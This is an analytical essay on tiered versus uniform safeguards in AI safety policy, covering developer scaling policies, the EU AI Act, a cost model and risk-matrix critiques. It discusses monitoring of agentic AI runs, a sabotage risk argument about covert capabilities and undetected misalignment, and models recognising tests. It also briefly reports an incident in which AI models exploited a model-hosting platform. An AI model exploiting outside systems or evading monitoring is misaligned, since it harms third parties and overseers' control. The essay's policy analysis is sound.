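# Tiered and uniform risk categories in AI safety policy

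## How risk tiers work

A risk tier is a category of AI models, data, uses or laboratories that carries its own set of requirements. More dangerous categories carry heavier requirements. Most AI safety policies work this way. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI, regulates others closely and leaves most alone. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that build the most capable models, have voluntary policies that require stronger safeguards for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon than for one that could not. A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, such as a filter against misuse, monitoring, security controls or an audit. Biologists have also sorted their laboratory work into four biosafety levels since the 1980s.

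The alternative to tiers is uniform protection, which applies the same safeguard to everything in scope, whatever its assessed risk. An airport uses uniform protection if every passenger walks through the same scanner, and tiers if officers wave some passengers through and search others. Many airports combine the two by scanning everyone and searching a few passengers further. The scanner is then a common floor, a minimum set of safeguards for every tier, and the higher tiers add to it.

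### The parts of a tier scheme

Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) set out the general theory in *Risk Tiers*, a memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group that had brought together experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. They define tiers as categories of expected harm that fix in advance which safeguards a system will get. A scale that rates danger but leaves the response open does not meet this definition.

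The first version of OpenAI's policy had four risk levels. The second, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), keeps only the top two, High and Critical. OpenAI's reason was that "low" and "medium" had played no part in how it ran the policy. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objected that the lower levels had helped people think about what different models could do. Both points seem right, since four levels give a better description, but a level must trigger something to be a tier in Caputo and colleagues' sense.

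Every scheme has to define what it sorts into tiers. If it sorts uses, the same model can be in a high tier when an employer ranks job applicants with it and a low tier when a shop recommends films with it. A model sorted by its capabilities stays in the same tier however it is used. Some schemes also sort organisations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must submit a risk analysis, and that they try to spare smaller developers unnecessary paperwork.

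Caputo and colleagues would sort risks by expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. In their illustration, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one are both acceptable, while a 95% chance of the insignificant harm and a 5% chance of the serious one are both unacceptable. These classifications depend on a value judgement about how much worse the serious harm is. If a single level of expected harm separates acceptable from unacceptable risks, the cutoff lies between 85% and 95% for the insignificant harm and between 1% and 5% for the serious one. Anyone who accepts these classifications would then be treating the serious harm as between 17 and 95 times as bad as the insignificant one (0.85 ÷ 0.05 and 0.95 ÷ 0.01).

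For many AI risks, nobody can supply such numbers. Estimates of how bad a loss of control over an AI system would be vary enormously, and damage to fundamental rights may not be quantifiable. The memo therefore recommends numerical estimates where they are possible, written scenarios where they are not, and tests of the model's capabilities if neither is workable. When scenarios are used, partial signs of a scenario mark the lower tiers and its full occurrence marks the top one. In practice, developers have mostly started with capability tests because they are relatively simple. But a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, and it doesn't cover who might misuse the model or whether the safeguards would hold.

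A cruder option is to sort models by a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the risk. The usual proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts by default as posing "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. A company can use both methods at once. OpenAI uses compute thresholds in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with its legal obligations, but not in its Preparedness Framework.

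A threshold is the line between one tier and the next. It can be a number, like the 10²⁵ figure, or a description, like OpenAI's High threshold for biology, which a model meets if it can give a "novice" meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The number is much easier to check, but the description is closer to what people fear. Since no measurement is exact, Caputo and colleagues want a safety buffer below each threshold, so that borderline systems go into the higher tier. They would make the buffer wider where measurement is poor, and wider still in the higher tiers.

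A developer can also use precautionary assignment, which means placing a model in the higher tier because it cannot rule the danger out. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company did this in August 2026 with a model called Astra. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level for hacking, so it tightened security before it knew for certain. Further tests a few weeks later showed that the model did meet the threshold, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports.

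Risk tiers require decisions about how much risk is acceptable, what threshold reflects that, and which side of the threshold a given model falls on. Caputo and colleagues think that companies are well placed to make the last decision, because they have the technical staff and are closest to the models, but that governments and the public should decide how much risk society accepts. They object that, without regulation, companies have been deciding that too. They also expect the temptation to cut corners to be strongest for the most advanced systems, which carry the most risk.

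The memo describes two approaches to setting a tier's requirements. Under a risk budget, the developer must reduce the risk to an acceptable level but may choose how. For example, it might find that a new method of training the model to refuse requests cuts successful misuse by 10% and costs $500,000 (the memo's numbers are arbitrary), and compare that with other ways of achieving the same reduction. Under the second approach, a regulator prescribes particular safeguards for each tier regardless of cost. A risk budget rewards developers for finding cheaper and better safeguards. Prescribing safeguards makes more sense while nobody can measure their effects well, or if regulators do not trust companies to weigh cost against risk honestly.

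Tiers in different schemes may measure different things. In the memo, a good enough safeguard can move a system into a lower tier, so the tier may describe the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. OpenAI's levels describe the model before safeguards, so a "High" model with excellent safeguards is still High. The company tests and rates a version that hardly ever refuses, and separately assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient.

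The last part is the schedule for reassessing a model's tier. Caputo and colleagues want developers to first classify a model before training, based on the planned compute, data and design, because some safeguards are needed during training, when a thief could already steal the model's weights (the numbers that make it work). They say developers should then test the model at intervals during training, after each main training phase, and again after release. A released model's tier can change even if the model doesn't, because someone may discover a new jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's refusals) or build software around the model that lets it do things its developers never tested.

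The table compares these parts across four schemes. AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are Anthropic's name for sets of safeguards matched to model capability. Anthropic now uses the term only for the protections on its existing models. For more capable future models, its policy describes the case for safety that a developer should be able to make.

| | Anthropic's ASLs | OpenAI's High and Critical levels | EU AI Act | Biosafety levels |
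|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it sorts | Safeguards for models | Models | AI systems | Laboratory work with biological agents |
| By what | Dangerous capability | Dangerous capability | Intended use, mainly | Hazard of the agent and the procedure |
| Thresholds | Descriptions, such as significant help with chemical or biological weapons for people with basic training | Descriptions; High adds significantly to an existing risk, Critical opens a new kind of threat | Legal lists of banned and high-risk uses | Severity of disease, how it spreads, whether treatment exists |
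| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | Lawmakers write the lists; providers classify their own systems | In the US, usually the lead scientist and the institution's biosafety committee |
| What tiers require | ASL-3: misuse filters, access controls, attack testing, tighter security | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well | Minimal risk: nothing. Limited: disclosure. High: risk management, documentation, human oversight. Unacceptable: a ban | From basic good practice at level 1 to sealed cabinets or air-supplied suits at level 4 |
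| When someone looks again | Every 3–6 months, and on release of a significantly more capable model | At any new or changed deployment that might plausibly reach a threshold | Yearly review of the lists; substantial change to a system | New agent, procedure or evidence |

Biosafety level 1 sets basic practices that laboratories at every higher level also follow. The AI Act, by contrast, places no mandatory requirements of its own on most minimal-risk systems, so any requirements they must meet come from other laws.

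### Two meanings of "uniform"

People use "uniform" to mean that the same rule applies either at every risk level or to every developer. These meanings are easy to confuse, but an argument for one kind of uniformity does not support the other.

Caputo and colleagues favour one set of risk tiers for every developer. They point out that society bears the combined risk from all companies, and that nobody can add up that risk while each company measures it in its own way. Anthropic's policy similarly makes recommendations for frontier developers generally, which get stricter as models become more capable. It keeps these recommendations separate from the company's own plans because, Anthropic argues, if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

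A rule can also be uniform within a single company. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced monitoring across all agentic uses of Astra, meaning those in which the model acts through tools and does more than answer questions. It applied this safeguard to all of them without sorting them into safer and riskier uses. Rules that every developer shares are better called "standardised", which leaves "uniform" for rules that ignore differences in risk.

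### Why sort, and why not

The usual argument for tiers starts from the burden of safeguards, which take money and computing power and get in the way of people who want to use AI for harmless things. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company's newer monitoring system needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to run. That is a lot of computing power to use on monitoring everything if most of what a company runs could do little damage.

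Expertise is scarcer than computing power. After a security incident in 2026, OpenAI's engineers reviewed research workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. By mid-August a significant number were still waiting, and the company was moving safety research to the new secure environments first. A tier scheme lets people choose the order of such a queue beforehand and for stated reasons.

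Tiers also make people plan. Caputo and colleagues emphasize that a company that has to write down which level of risk is unacceptable, and what it will do on reaching that level, commits itself before it has a finished product and a launch date to protect. Outsiders can read the commitment and argue with it.

The argument for uniformity is that one rule is simpler to follow and to check. Without tiers, nobody can put a system in the wrong one or adjust a product just enough to stay below a threshold. Sorting systems into tiers also takes work, which can get harder as models improve. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its newest models had reached a threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgement had become more subjective than it would like. By then it had stopped relying on that judgement alone and had promised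 a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than its Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model reached the threshold.

That promise still has a cutoff, Opus 4.5. Uniform protection always has a limited scope, and someone can misjudge or game whether a system falls within it. Uniformity therefore removes sorting errors only inside that scope. How much that is worth depends on how wide the scope is and whether the systems near the cutoff are dangerous.

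### How sorting fails

Misclassification means placing a system in the wrong tier. If the tier is too low (a false negative), a dangerous system goes without the safeguards it needs. If it is too high (a false positive), resources go to safeguards that do little. Weak testing can cause false negatives by making a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that some of its capability tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low, and began to track such gaps.

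Threshold gaming means changing a product, a measurement or a definition to stay in a lower tier without lowering the risk. Suppose a developer plans a training run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the AI Act's threshold. It cuts the run by a tenth, to 0.99 × 10²⁵, and makes up the loss with better training data. The model is now under the threshold but exactly as capable as the one originally planned. An outsider would find it hard to tell this from an honest gain in efficiency.

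Tiered schemes can lead to neglect of the lower tiers because they direct attention to the higher ones. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that its monitoring had concentrated on the workloads it considered riskiest and had not covered all the runs in which models used tools. It widened the coverage after an incident in which OpenAI models exploited Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not say that the incident began in an unmonitored run, so the gap in monitoring may not have caused harm. The new rule covers all tool-using evaluations and reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward), but only for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

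## When sorting by risk costs less than protecting everything

Sorting by risk can lead to misclassification, gaming and neglect, while protecting everything wastes safeguards on things that never needed them. A small cost model makes it possible to compare these drawbacks.

### A cost model

Suppose a company or regulator has many items to deal with, such as models, uses or datasets. A share p of them is dangerous, and each dangerous item causes a loss L unless it has a safeguard. The safeguard costs c per item and, for now, always works. Protecting every item therefore costs c per item and prevents all losses.

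Under tiering, someone first sorts the items at a cost of k each. Sorting catches a fraction s of the dangerous items and wrongly flags a fraction f of the harmless ones. Only flagged items get the safeguard. The cost per item is

k + c[ps + (1 − p)f] + p(1 − s)L

The first term is the cost of sorting, the second is the cost of safeguards for flagged items, and the third is the loss from dangerous items that sorting missed. Tiering wins if the total is less than c, which rearranges to

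k + p(1 − s)(L − c) < c(1 − p)(1 − f)

Sorting by risk costs less than protecting everything when the money saved by not protecting correctly identified harmless items exceeds the cost of sorting plus the net loss from missed dangerous items. The net loss on each missed item is the loss it causes minus the cost of the safeguard it would have received.

In an illustrative set of 1,000 items, 5% are dangerous (p = 0.05). Sorting costs 1 per item (k = 1), catches 90% of the dangerous items (s = 0.9) and wrongly flags 10% of the rest (f = 0.1). The safeguard costs 100 (c = 100) and averts a loss of 10,000 (L = 10,000). These numbers do not estimate the cost of any real AI safeguard.

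Sorting flags 45 of the 50 dangerous items and 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Safeguards for these 140 items cost 14,000, the sorting costs 1,000, and the five missed items cause losses of 50,000. The total is 65,000, or 65 per item, compared with 100 per item for uniform protection. Either policy is much better than doing nothing, which would cost 500 per item.

Changing any one of three assumptions is enough to reverse the result:

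| Change | Tiering, cost per item | Uniform protection, cost per item | Average loss on an item that sorting clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 100 | 58 |
| Sorting catches 80% of dangerous items | 114.5 | 100 | 116 |
| Each harmless-looking item left alone has a small loss of 50 | 107.75 | 100 | 108 |
| The safeguard costs 50 | 58 | 50 | 58 |

Leaving an item unprotected makes sense only if its expected loss is smaller than the cost of protecting it. Ignoring the small cost of sorting, tiering costs less than protecting everything when this is true, on average, of the items it leaves unprotected.

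If the catch rate falls to 80%, through gaming or honest error, sorting misses ten dangerous items per thousand instead of five. The extra misses add 50,000 in losses and save only 500 in safeguards. Sorting costs less than protecting everything only while the catch rate stays above about 83%, so this tier scheme can tolerate only a small drop.

Even a small loss of 50 on each harmless-looking item makes tiering the worse policy. The safeguard costs 100, so it isn't worth buying for such an item by itself, but leaving the item unprotected now saves only 50. These savings no longer cover the losses on the dangerous items that sorting misses. With perfect sorting, tiering would still cost less.

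Cheaper safeguards favour uniform protection because they do nothing about missed items, which account for 50 of tiering's original cost of 65.

False positives matter much less than misses in this example. Sorting could wrongly flag almost 47% of harmless items before tiering cost more than uniform protection. It is therefore worth accepting many false positives to avoid a few misses. If a lower threshold raised the catch rate to 95% and the false positive rate to 30%, the cost of tiering would fall from 65 to about 59. This supports safety buffers and precautionary assignment, at least when a miss costs 100 times as much as a safeguard.

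L is the least certain number for AI. If nothing else changes, tiering is worse than protecting everything once L exceeds 17,000, which is less than double the original figure. Estimates of the harm from losing control of an AI system vary by far more than a factor of two.

### Treat everyone, test first or treat no one

Doctors face the same choice when they suspect a disease. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for the probability that the patient has the disease. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and let the result decide the treatment. The thresholds depend on how reliable and risky the test is and on the benefits and risks of the treatment.

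The cost model has the same structure. With the original numbers, if p is the share of items that are dangerous, sorting costs 11 + 1,080p per item, protecting everything costs 100, and doing nothing costs 10,000p. Doing nothing is cheapest when p is below about 0.12%, sorting is cheapest between about 0.12% and 8.2%, and protecting everything is cheapest above that. If sorting were impossible, protecting everything would become cheaper than doing nothing once p passed 1%, the cost of the safeguard divided by the loss it averts.

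Worse sorting narrows the middle range. A catch rate of 80% lowers the range's upper end from 8.2% to 4.3%. The example's 5% is above that limit, so uniform protection is the better choice in that row of the table.

If AI models become more capable and a larger share of them is dangerous, the best policy could change from ignoring them to sorting them by risk, and then to protecting all of them. A tier scheme that was right for one generation of models might be wrong for the next, even if its tests were just as accurate.

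A doctor can often estimate the probability of a disease from records of past patients. Nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes, so a policymaker may not know which of the three ranges applies.

### Exemptions for small firms

Economists have mostly studied tiers based on firm size. Their usual argument is about the cost of safeguards, and it can hold even if small firms are no safer than large ones.

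Bradford, in *Does Size Matter?* (2004), gives a simple version. Complying with a rule has a fixed cost, such as working out what the rule requires, and a cost that grows with the size of the firm. If the benefit of the rule grows in proportion to size, there is a break-even size:

fixed cost ÷ (benefit per unit of size − variable cost per unit of size)

For example, if the fixed cost is 1,000 and each unit of output adds 2 in costs and 7 in benefits, the rule's costs exceed its benefits for firms that make fewer than 200 units.

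One objection is that small firms do disproportionate harm. Bradford replies that some exemption would still be efficient, because as a firm gets smaller, the benefit of regulating it shrinks towards zero but the fixed cost does not. This seems right for a factory whose pollution depends on its output, but it is much less convincing for AI, since a small company with a very capable model might be able to cause as much harm as a large one.

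Exemptions also create costs. In a companion article, *The Cost of Regulatory Exemptions* (2004), Bradford lists specifying who is exempt, enforcing the boundary and dealing with firms that change their behaviour to qualify. An exemption is efficient only if regulating the exempt firms would cost more than the benefit of regulating them plus these extra costs. In the cost model, many of the extra costs would be part of k, which could rise from 1 to 36 before tiering lost its advantage.

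Brock and Evans analysed lighter rules for smaller firms more formally in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (1985). In their model, the regulator taxes harmful activity, and collecting the tax imposes administrative costs on both the firm and the agency. They found that if compliance is proportionally cheaper for larger firms, tiered rules can sometimes leave some people better off and nobody worse off. They also recognised that tiering "preserves inefficient small businesses whose operation decreases social welfare".

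*Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow 2017) drops the assumption that the regulator can see what type of firm it is dealing with. In this model, the regulator sees only how much each firm produces, and exempts every firm at or below a certain output. The most efficient firms produce more than this limit and accept regulation. Firms of middling efficiency produce exactly the limit, and the least efficient produce less.

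Raising the limit leads some regulated firms to shrink until they are exempt. Each unit they produce then does more harm, but they produce fewer units. Suppose a firm goes from making 100 regulated units that each do 1 unit of harm to making 40 unregulated ones. Total harm falls from 100 to 80 if each unregulated unit does 2 units of harm, but rises to 120 if each does 3. Staying below a threshold can therefore be good for society. For example, an AI developer that trains a less capable model to avoid a rule may have lowered the risk.

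Kaplow shows that the best exemption can be zero no matter how expensive compliance is. A firm that is only just willing to shrink to qualify saves exactly as much in compliance costs as it loses in profit, so only the change in harm matters. The exemption also attracts new firms that could not have afforded to operate under the rules, and none of their output is regulated. If unregulated output is harmful enough, any exemption makes things worse. Once firms can respond to the threshold, a more expensive safeguard therefore need not strengthen the case for tiering over uniform protection, as it always does in the simple cost model.

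A regulator could also grant exemptions case by case. Earnhart, Jacobson and colleagues find in *Discretionary Exemptions from Environmental Regulation* that this can improve welfare, and perhaps even reduce pollution, by shifting pollution control to firms that can do it more cheaply. But their favourable results assume a regulator who is fully informed, benevolent and free of constraints. AI companies that classify their own models fall far short of this ideal because they have a stake in the result.

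### When categories put risks in the wrong order

The cost model describes sorting errors with two numbers, s and f. Some of these errors come from bad measurements, but coarse categories can cause them even when every measurement is right.

The best-known criticism concerns the risk matrix, a table with frequency rated along one side and severity along the other, in which each cell has a priority such as low, medium or high. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. They can give very different risks the same rating, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

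*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells one of Cox's examples, which uses a matrix from a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency rating, but an ounce counts as negligible, so the first leak is rated a medium risk and the second a high one. Yet the first leak spills 840 ounces (52.5 pounds) a week, more than five times as much as the second. An AI policy based only on the severity of single incidents could similarly underrate minor harms that happen constantly.

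Risk matrices misrank some hazards partly because of their geometry. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that if risk is frequency multiplied by severity, hazards of equal risk lie on a curve. That curve cuts through the matrix's straight-edged cells. Wherever a top-priority cell shares an edge with a bottom-priority one, some hazards in the bottom-priority cell are worse than some in the top-priority cell. A matrix therefore needs at least three categories to separate its highest risks reliably from its lowest. With only two, protected and unprotected, some unprotected hazards will always be worse than some protected ones.

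The matrix does worse when severe events are rare and mild ones common, which is the usual pattern. In one example, frequency and severity each range from 0 to 1, with 0.5 separating low from high, and always add up to 0.75. A hazard with severity 0.7 and frequency 0.05 has a risk of 0.035, but the matrix rates it medium because its severity is high. A hazard with severity 0.35 and frequency 0.4 has a risk of 0.14, four times as much, but gets a low rating. Every medium hazard in this example is less risky than every low one. Cox calls the matrix "worse than useless" in such cases, because choosing at random would do better.

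How often this happens in practice is less clear. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, used Canadian data to test a matrix on 12 infections that people can catch from blood transfusions. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), but the matrix still put the low and medium risks in the right order, although the low category covered a thousandfold range of risk. Serious misranking appeared only after the researchers added hypothetical hazards that fitted the general pattern. This was a fairly easy test because few of the real hazards fell in the higher categories. The researchers concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them.

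Better design can remove some of the errors. A review of oil-industry risk matrices, published in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT, found that most of the papers it examined had coloured the cells inconsistently, with some "red" cells less risky than some "yellow" ones. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes a coherent framework for multi-level public warnings, starting from probabilistic forecasts of a hazard's severity. AI developers' capability thresholds don't use a matrix, but each tier can still contain very different risks.

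### What the model leaves out

The cost model uses averages, so it ignores whether errors happen together. In the original example, sorting misses five of the 50 dangerous items. If the misses are independent, the number will usually be close to five. But suppose all 50 items go through the same test, which has a one-in-ten chance of a blind spot that hides them all. The average cost of tiering is still 65 per item, but there is a one-in-ten chance of losing 500,000 and otherwise no loss. Capability tests could easily fail this way, since a developer may use the same methods on all its models. Uniform protection has a similar weakness if it depends entirely on one safeguard and that safeguard has a flaw.

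Correlated errors matter most when losses are irreversible. In the model, a one-in-ten chance of losing 500,000 counts the same as a certain loss of 50,000, which is reasonable only for someone who could recover from the larger loss. People can also use a recoverable loss to correct a misplaced threshold, but after an irreversible one they may not get the chance. Both points are reasons to protect more than the averages alone would justify, though not necessarily everything.

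Real safeguards are also only partly effective, which favors tiering. If the safeguard averts half of each loss, uniform protection costs 350 per item and tiering costs 290. Both cost far more than before, but tiering's advantage grows from 35 to 60 because leaving a dangerous item unprotected adds less loss when the safeguard would have averted only half of it. Kaplow similarly finds that a larger exemption looks better when regulated output remains harmful, though his reason is that firms produce less of it when they shrink to qualify.

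Finally, the model assumes that uniform protection is as strong as the protection in the top tier. A rule that applies to everyone may be much weaker, because it has to be affordable for the harmless majority. Suppose the uniform safeguard costs only 20 but averts only 60% of each loss. Uniform protection then costs 220 per item, more than three times as much as tiering.

That same weak safeguard is useful as a common floor. If every item gets it and flagged items also get the strong one, the total cost is 55 per item, compared with 65 for tiering alone and 100 for strong uniform protection. The floor also reduces the loss from sorting errors. If the catch rate falls from 90% to 80%, the total rises to 74.5 with the floor and to 114.5 with tiering alone. The floor is worth having if it averts at least as much loss as it costs. At a 90% catch rate, a floor that costs 20 has to avert at least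 40% of the loss from missed dangerous items. At 80%, averting 20% is enough.

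## Sorting models by capability

Anthropic and OpenAI sort their models by what the models can do, or can help someone else do. Missing a dangerous model could be catastrophic, so weighing the two kinds of error by their harm would favour accepting many false positives to avoid one miss. Both companies have roughly done this by applying the stronger safeguards when they could not show that a model was below a threshold.

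### From a threat to a set of safeguards

The process starts with a threat model, a specific account of how an AI model could lead to harm. One of Anthropic's threat models concerns people with an undergraduate-level science education who use AI to make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic turns this into a capability threshold, which describes what the AI model can do. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help such people make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and use it.

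A separate threshold covers new kinds of weapon. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities that has everything it needs except a specialist, one of the few hundred people in the world who could design the weapon. A model crosses this threshold if it can take the specialist's place and the weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The first threshold measures a different ability, so a model that can explain known methods to beginners could cross it and still be of little use to this team.

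The developer then tests the model. Nobody can test directly whether a model would help a stranger build a weapon, so every test measures a substitute, such as knowledge of biology or success at a harmless laboratory task. Experts have to judge what the results imply about the real danger. Company leaders use that judgement to decide whether the model is over the threshold, which determines the safeguards.

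The threat model also affects which safeguards matter most. For the first weapons threshold, Anthropic worries mainly about many users getting access to an unguarded model. It thinks a jailbreak that works on almost any request is more likely to cause this than theft of the model's weights. The ASL-3 safeguards therefore include classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous content in requests and answers.

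Sorting can go wrong before anyone runs a test, because a company can't sort models by a danger if its policy sets no threshold for it. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, the ability that put Astra in OpenAI's top tier. Two companies could therefore get identical results from the same tests on the same model and still classify it differently. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy also removed radiological and nuclear weapons without explaining why.

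### From levels of models to separate thresholds

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. It was a set of if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of capability, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards, and would pause development and deployment if those safeguards were not ready. The term "AI Safety Level" (ASL) referred to both the models and the safeguards. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, because it found it hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

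In Version 2, released in October 2024, ASLs came to mean only sets of safeguards, and a new list of capability thresholds determined when each set applied. This let Anthropic match safeguards to particular abilities. For example, a model might be good at biology but poor at AI research, and a single level for the whole model would hide that difference.

The second version also required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, using the best tests available at the time. The first version had relied on tests chosen in advance, which Anthropic argued might miss new risks or trigger the safeguards too early.

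Some of the original thresholds had been too low. Version 1 required stricter safeguards for any model that could copy itself to other computers and keep itself running. Anthropic later concluded that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not need ASL-3 safeguards, so it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing.

Anthropic also gave up on an exact safety buffer. Its first policy called for a sixfold margin of scale between the point at which test results triggered a warning and the threshold. By 2024 Anthropic had found that it could not predict capabilities confidently enough to set such a margin. Caputo and colleagues want wider buffers where measurement is poor, but a developer that can't measure capabilities well may not know how wide to make them.

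In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped its original promise to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. It said that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The ability to help a state weapons programme and the ability to automate AI research, for instance, call for different safeguards and might arrive in either order.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly sets separate "critical capability levels" for different dangers. It also uses "early warning" tests, which are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels.

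### The zone of ambiguity in biology

Anthropic began using its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Its models had clearly come close to the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but the tests could not determine whether any had crossed it.

By February 2026, Anthropic's models knew enough biology to pass most of the tests it could run quickly and easily. Failing such a test is good evidence of safety, since a model can hardly teach a beginner a procedure it doesn't understand. Passing is much weaker evidence of danger, because laboratory work also takes practical skill that a beginner may not pick up from written advice. Anthropic was therefore in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", where it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low but couldn't argue strongly that it was high either.

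Wet-lab trials, in which people do real laboratory work, provide more realistic evidence. Anthropic supported an extensive one, but the results remained ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish. A late finding that the model helped can still be useful, because newer models are probably at least as helpful, but a finding that it gave no real help would be very little evidence about newer models.

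In the cost model, a test that flags almost every new model as dangerous has a false positive rate close to 100%. It may still catch all the dangerous models, but sorting saves money only by identifying harmless ones, and this test identifies almost none of them.

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. METR (2026) reported that the model solved some tasks that no public model it had tested had solved, and that the tasks were too few and too easy to put an upper limit on the model's ability. METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement on earlier trends, information from Anthropic, and the model's mistakes, such as choosing poor measures of success in an open-ended research task.

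Evidence from actual misuse could help sort models by capability. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that Anthropic blocked multiple accounts whose use of its models could have supported bioweapons development. This is some evidence that the threat is real, but it doesn't show how much the models would have helped, which is what the threshold depends on.

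Anthropic responded to the ambiguity by assigning its models to the higher-risk category as a precaution. In August 2026, according to a news report on the trading platform Webull, the company was acting as though its models could significantly assist people seeking chemical or biological weapons. This settled which safeguards to use. But Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, and it found that "we can't rule it out" was a weak argument for action.

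### Why version 3 asks for an argument

In February 2026, Version 3 replaced the list of controls that future models would need with a description of what a developer should be able to argue. At the threshold for new weapons, for example, the developer should make a strong case that using the model or stealing its weights would not make even well-resourced attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

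Anthropic gave two main reasons. It had found a specific list of controls too rigid for models that did not exist yet, and it doubted that one company could meet the highest standards alone. RAND, a research organisation, has described a scale of security levels for model weights. It considers the top level "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

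Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives an example of such an argument in its case against sabotage, which consists of eight claims. Among these are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that their known misalignment (a tendency to act against their developer's intentions) has a low expected harm, and that they are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Others concern whether monitoring and other safeguards would stop a catastrophe if the models were misaligned after all. Anthropic also lists ways the argument could be wrong, for example if the models recognise tests more often than it believes.

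An argument lets a developer replace one safeguard with a better one without rewriting the policy. It resembles the risk budget that Caputo and colleagues describe, in which the developer must reach an acceptable level of risk but may choose how. But an argument is much harder to check than a list. An inspector can see whether a company restricts access to its weights, but needs expertise and often secret data to judge whether severe misalignment is "very unlikely".

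Anthropic recognises that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and would like outside bodies to decide. Its own policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model over the threshold for automated AI research and has significant redactions, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for a review.

The bigger change was to Anthropic's commitments. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3 divides the safeguards at each threshold into those Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what its competitors do and a stricter set it recommends for the whole industry. At the threshold for new weapons, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of its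 models, while its recommendation for the industry would probably mean security against much more capable attackers.

Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. If it has a model over the threshold for automated AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay as needed until its own measures match theirs. Anthropic admits that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether either promise applies.

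Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3, mainly because it dropped the pledge to pause. They think this makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A company that releases a model after publishing a report admitting high risk will alarm the public less than one that stops work. They also worry that other developers will weaken their own policies without adding anything in return, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

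Williams and Freund became more positive about the revised policy after studying it more closely. The earlier policy already had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was moving ahead without equivalent ones, so its pledge was weaker than many readers believed. Williams and Freund would rather have a company admit its constraints than retain a promise it won't keep. They value the regular risk reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

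The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to conclude that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could bring very burdensome safeguards or a pause. Version 3 reduces this incentive by requiring less of Anthropic at the higher thresholds. That should make the company's classifications more honest, but an honest classification protects people only if it leads to useful action.

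### The threshold for automated AI research

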